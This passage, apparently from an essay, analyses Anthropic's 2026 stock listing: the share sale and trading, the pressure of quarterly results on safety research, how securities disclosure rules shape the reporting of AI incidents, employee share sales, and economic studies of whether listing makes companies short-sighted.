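The offer price was $83 a share, above the initial range of $70 to $78, and it valued Anthropic at about $1,500bn. *Ιστορική IPO για την Anthropic*, a Greek report from advertising.gr, puts the basic offering at $81.3bn. The banks then used their option to buy more shares, which raised the total to $93.5bn. Anthropic also sold $26.0bn of Class N shares privately to seven technology companies, according to its closing announcement (Anthropic, 2026). About $2bn of the money went to existing shareholders who sold stock, whom the Greek report identifies as the seven co-founders. They sold less than 2% of their combined holdings.

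The private sale made Anthropic a little less dependent on conditions set by its suppliers. Google had agreed to provide another $20bn subject to conditions, and it paid half of that in advance by buying about $10bn of shares at the listing. AMD, a chipmaker, paid $2.5bn that it would otherwise have owed only when its chips reached delivery milestones. Anthropic keeps this $12.5bn even if a pause later slows its growth.

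Trading was erratic. The shares opened at $111.50 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*) but ended the first day at $97.17. On the afternoon of 23 November they were down to $85.58, while the rest of the market rose. *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles* (Moadel, 2026) listed Anthropic's governance among the risks to the price, along with the many shares that insiders would soon be free to sell. The shares closed at $82.79 on 25 November, just below the offer price, but were trading at about $121 by 3 December.

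This makes it hard to learn much from the rise of about 8% on 30 November, when Amodei prominently announced the training delay. The shares had risen 10.9% the previous trading day without any such announcement, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 10.9%*. A newly listed company whose price moves this much could gain or lose $100bn in market value in a day for reasons unrelated to safety, so the shares could have risen even if investors slightly disliked the delay.

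The price is also only weak evidence of what investors think of the governance structure. Anthropic sold its shares above the range it had first proposed, so the structure clearly didn't put buyers off altogether. But buyers weren't offered the same company with ordinary voting rights. They might have paid more for it, or less if they thought founders who had made them rich would do worse with shareholders interfering.

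### Quarterly results and the cost of research

Anthropic must now publish its results every quarter, so investors can regularly compare its growth with their expectations, and managers risk disappointing them each time.

Managers can improve a quarter's results by taking resources from long-term safety research, without announcing any change of policy. Most of Anthropic's compute went to training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. An executive worried about missing a revenue forecast could move some of that compute to paying customers for a few weeks. Investors would see the higher revenue but not which experiments had stopped, just as outsiders didn't learn what OpenAI's Superalignment team was missing until former staff talked to reporters.

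The training delay gives an early indication of how Anthropic's managers handle this pressure. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that they have moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work, including some senior technical leaders. Dozens had already moved, mostly from the teams that train and run the models. If the next model arrives late, the lost sales will probably affect the 2027 results, and managers will have to explain those results to shareholders who can now compare Anthropic's growth with OpenAI's reported growth each quarter. Continuing the safety work after a disappointing quarter would be better evidence of independence than starting it with more than $100bn of new money.

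### How disclosure rules affect safety information

A listed company that hides a serious incident risks lawsuits from investors. Those who bought shares in the offering can sue over a materially false or misleading prospectus without proving that anyone lied on purpose. For later statements, investors generally have to show intent or recklessness. In both cases, a warning that something "could" happen may be misleading if it already has.

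In 2018, Alphabet found a flaw in Google+, its former social network, that had exposed users' data. It didn't tell investors and kept referring them to its general warnings about such problems. A US appeals court let the shareholders' lawsuit go ahead in 2021, and Alphabet later settled it for $350m. If Anthropic's models broke into another organization's systems and the company kept describing such break-ins as only a possibility, its shareholders could similarly argue that it had misled them. Anthropic therefore has a stronger reason to disclose such an incident than it had as a private company.

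US rules also require listed companies to report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted this requirement in 2023 with hackers in mind, and it covers incidents that threaten the company's own systems and information. It would therefore apply if someone stole Claude's weights, but might not if Claude attacked someone else's systems. A near miss that causes the company no losses might not count as material, although other developers could learn a lot from it.

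The same laws can discourage a company from volunteering such information. In 2024 the US Supreme Court confirmed that pure silence doesn't violate the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, though a misleading half-truth can. A lawyer advising a developer after a near miss might therefore recommend saying nothing, because a detailed report would give investors more statements to challenge in court. If the report lowered the value of a $1,500bn company by 1%, shareholders would lose $15bn on paper. Engineers who wanted to warn other developers would have to argue that doing so was worth the possible loss.

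Private warnings to other developers raise a different problem, because listed companies generally can't give important unpublished information to selected shareholders who might trade on it. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all own Anthropic shares and belong to the Frontier Model Forum. If Anthropic used the Forum to tell them about an alarming capability in an unreleased model, it would be giving some of its shareholders news that might affect its share price.

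The law allows this if the recipients agree to keep the information confidential, and the Forum already restricts how members use what they receive. So the rules shouldn't stop developers from exchanging warnings, but they will probably slow the exchange, because lawyers will want to check who is receiving a warning and whether that company is about to buy or sell shares. The delay hardly matters for ordinary jailbreaks, but it could matter a great deal for the rare warning that is both urgent and likely to lower the share price.

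Listing seems likely to make developers publicly disclose more of the incidents large enough to affect investors, but also to make them more careful about sharing smaller ones. That would be bad for safety research, because researchers often learn most from failures that did little harm. A law requiring all developers to report near misses would help, since no company would stand out by reporting its own.

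### Employees who can sell

Lock-up agreements usually stop insiders from selling shares for a time after an offering. Anthropic's first large release begins on 15 December, when staff can start selling about 303m shares, worth about $37bn at the 3 December price. More shares become available in the following months. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, had already sold $75.2m of stock on 27 November, about 29% of his holding, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Price Up 8.3%*.

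Anthropic's staff would soon be able to sell shares, so they had a reason to dislike bad news in early December. Anthropic still announced its training delay about two weeks before they could sell. A long prospectus had already disclosed the delay, and managers could have left the news there if they had mainly wanted to protect the share price until their colleagues could sell.

Once employees have sold some shares, they may become more willing to support a pause. A researcher with $5m in a bank and $5m in Anthropic stock loses half as much from a fall in the price as one with $10m in stock. He can also afford to resign and say why. OpenAI's staff were in the opposite position in November 2023, when the dispute over Altman threatened a share sale that hadn't yet happened. But those who sell and leave lose their votes as employees, and the people who care most about safety might be the first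 to go.

### Whether listing makes companies short-sighted

Economists have tried for years to find out whether the stock market makes companies neglect the long term. They can't just compare a company before and after its listing, because companies tend to list after a run of good ideas, and some decline would follow even if they stayed private.

Shai Bernstein (2015) addressed this problem in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* by comparing about 1,500 American companies that completed an offering with about 300 that applied for one and then withdrew. Companies may also withdraw because they are in trouble, so he used movements in the Nasdaq index during the two months after each application. A fall in the index makes a company more likely to withdraw but has little to do with the quality of its research. Among companies whose decision depended on the index, listing was therefore close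 to random.

The companies that listed produced about as many patents as before, but later patents cited theirs roughly 40% less than if they had stayed private, which suggests that the work was less original. Some of the best inventors left, and those who stayed became less productive. The listed companies partly made up for this by hiring new inventors and buying other companies' inventions.

*Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, by John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist (2015), looked at investment more generally. It matched listed American companies with private ones of similar size in the same industry. The private companies invested roughly 7% of their assets a year, compared with roughly 4% for the listed ones, and responded much more strongly to new opportunities. The gap was widest in industries where share prices react most to earnings news, as one would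 expect if managers of listed companies were cutting investment to protect their quarterly results.

This second comparison is easier to criticize, because companies that appear similar may have stayed private for reasons that also affect their investment. It also mostly measures spending on assets such as buildings and equipment. *Investment Differences Between Public and Private Firms* (Naomi Feldman and colleagues, 2021) used tax returns and found that listed companies invested more than comparable private ones, particularly in research and development.

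The legal scholar Mark Roe goes further, arguing in *Missing the Target* (2022) that stock market short-termism does little harm to the economy as a whole. American spending on research and development has risen over the decades in which people have complained about short-termism. Investors have also paid very high prices for technology companies whose profits were years away. If some listed companies cut good projects, private companies and venture capitalists can take them up.

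Anthropic's offering supports Roe's general point, since its buyers were paying for profits far in the future. His last argument applies less well to safety research. A venture capitalist can fund a drug that a listed company has abandoned, but can't easily fund experiments on an unreleased model that only its developer can use. Investors who accept years of spending on data centres also may not accept spending on research whose best result might be a decision not to sell anything.

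The studies are also a poor match for Anthropic. The companies Bernstein studied applied to list between 1985 and 2003, and most were tiny compared with Anthropic. His findings apply to companies that would have changed their plans if the market had fallen, but Anthropic listed even though the Nasdaq 100 had fallen sharply two weeks before its debut. Anthropic had also been answering to impatient private investors for years, so listing may change it less than it changed a small family business in Asker and colleagues' data.

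Founder control weakens the comparison further. Managers of an ordinary listed company may avoid risky research because shareholders could replace them or sell to a hostile bidder. Bernstein found that originality declined less where the chief executive also chaired the board and so was harder to remove. Anthropic's founders are even better protected from shareholders, though the Trust's directors could dismiss the chief executive.

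But the founders could keep all their votes and still lose the people who do the safety research. Bernstein found that inventors left partly because listing had made their shares easy to sell, and Anthropic's researchers will have the same opportunity, at far higher prices.
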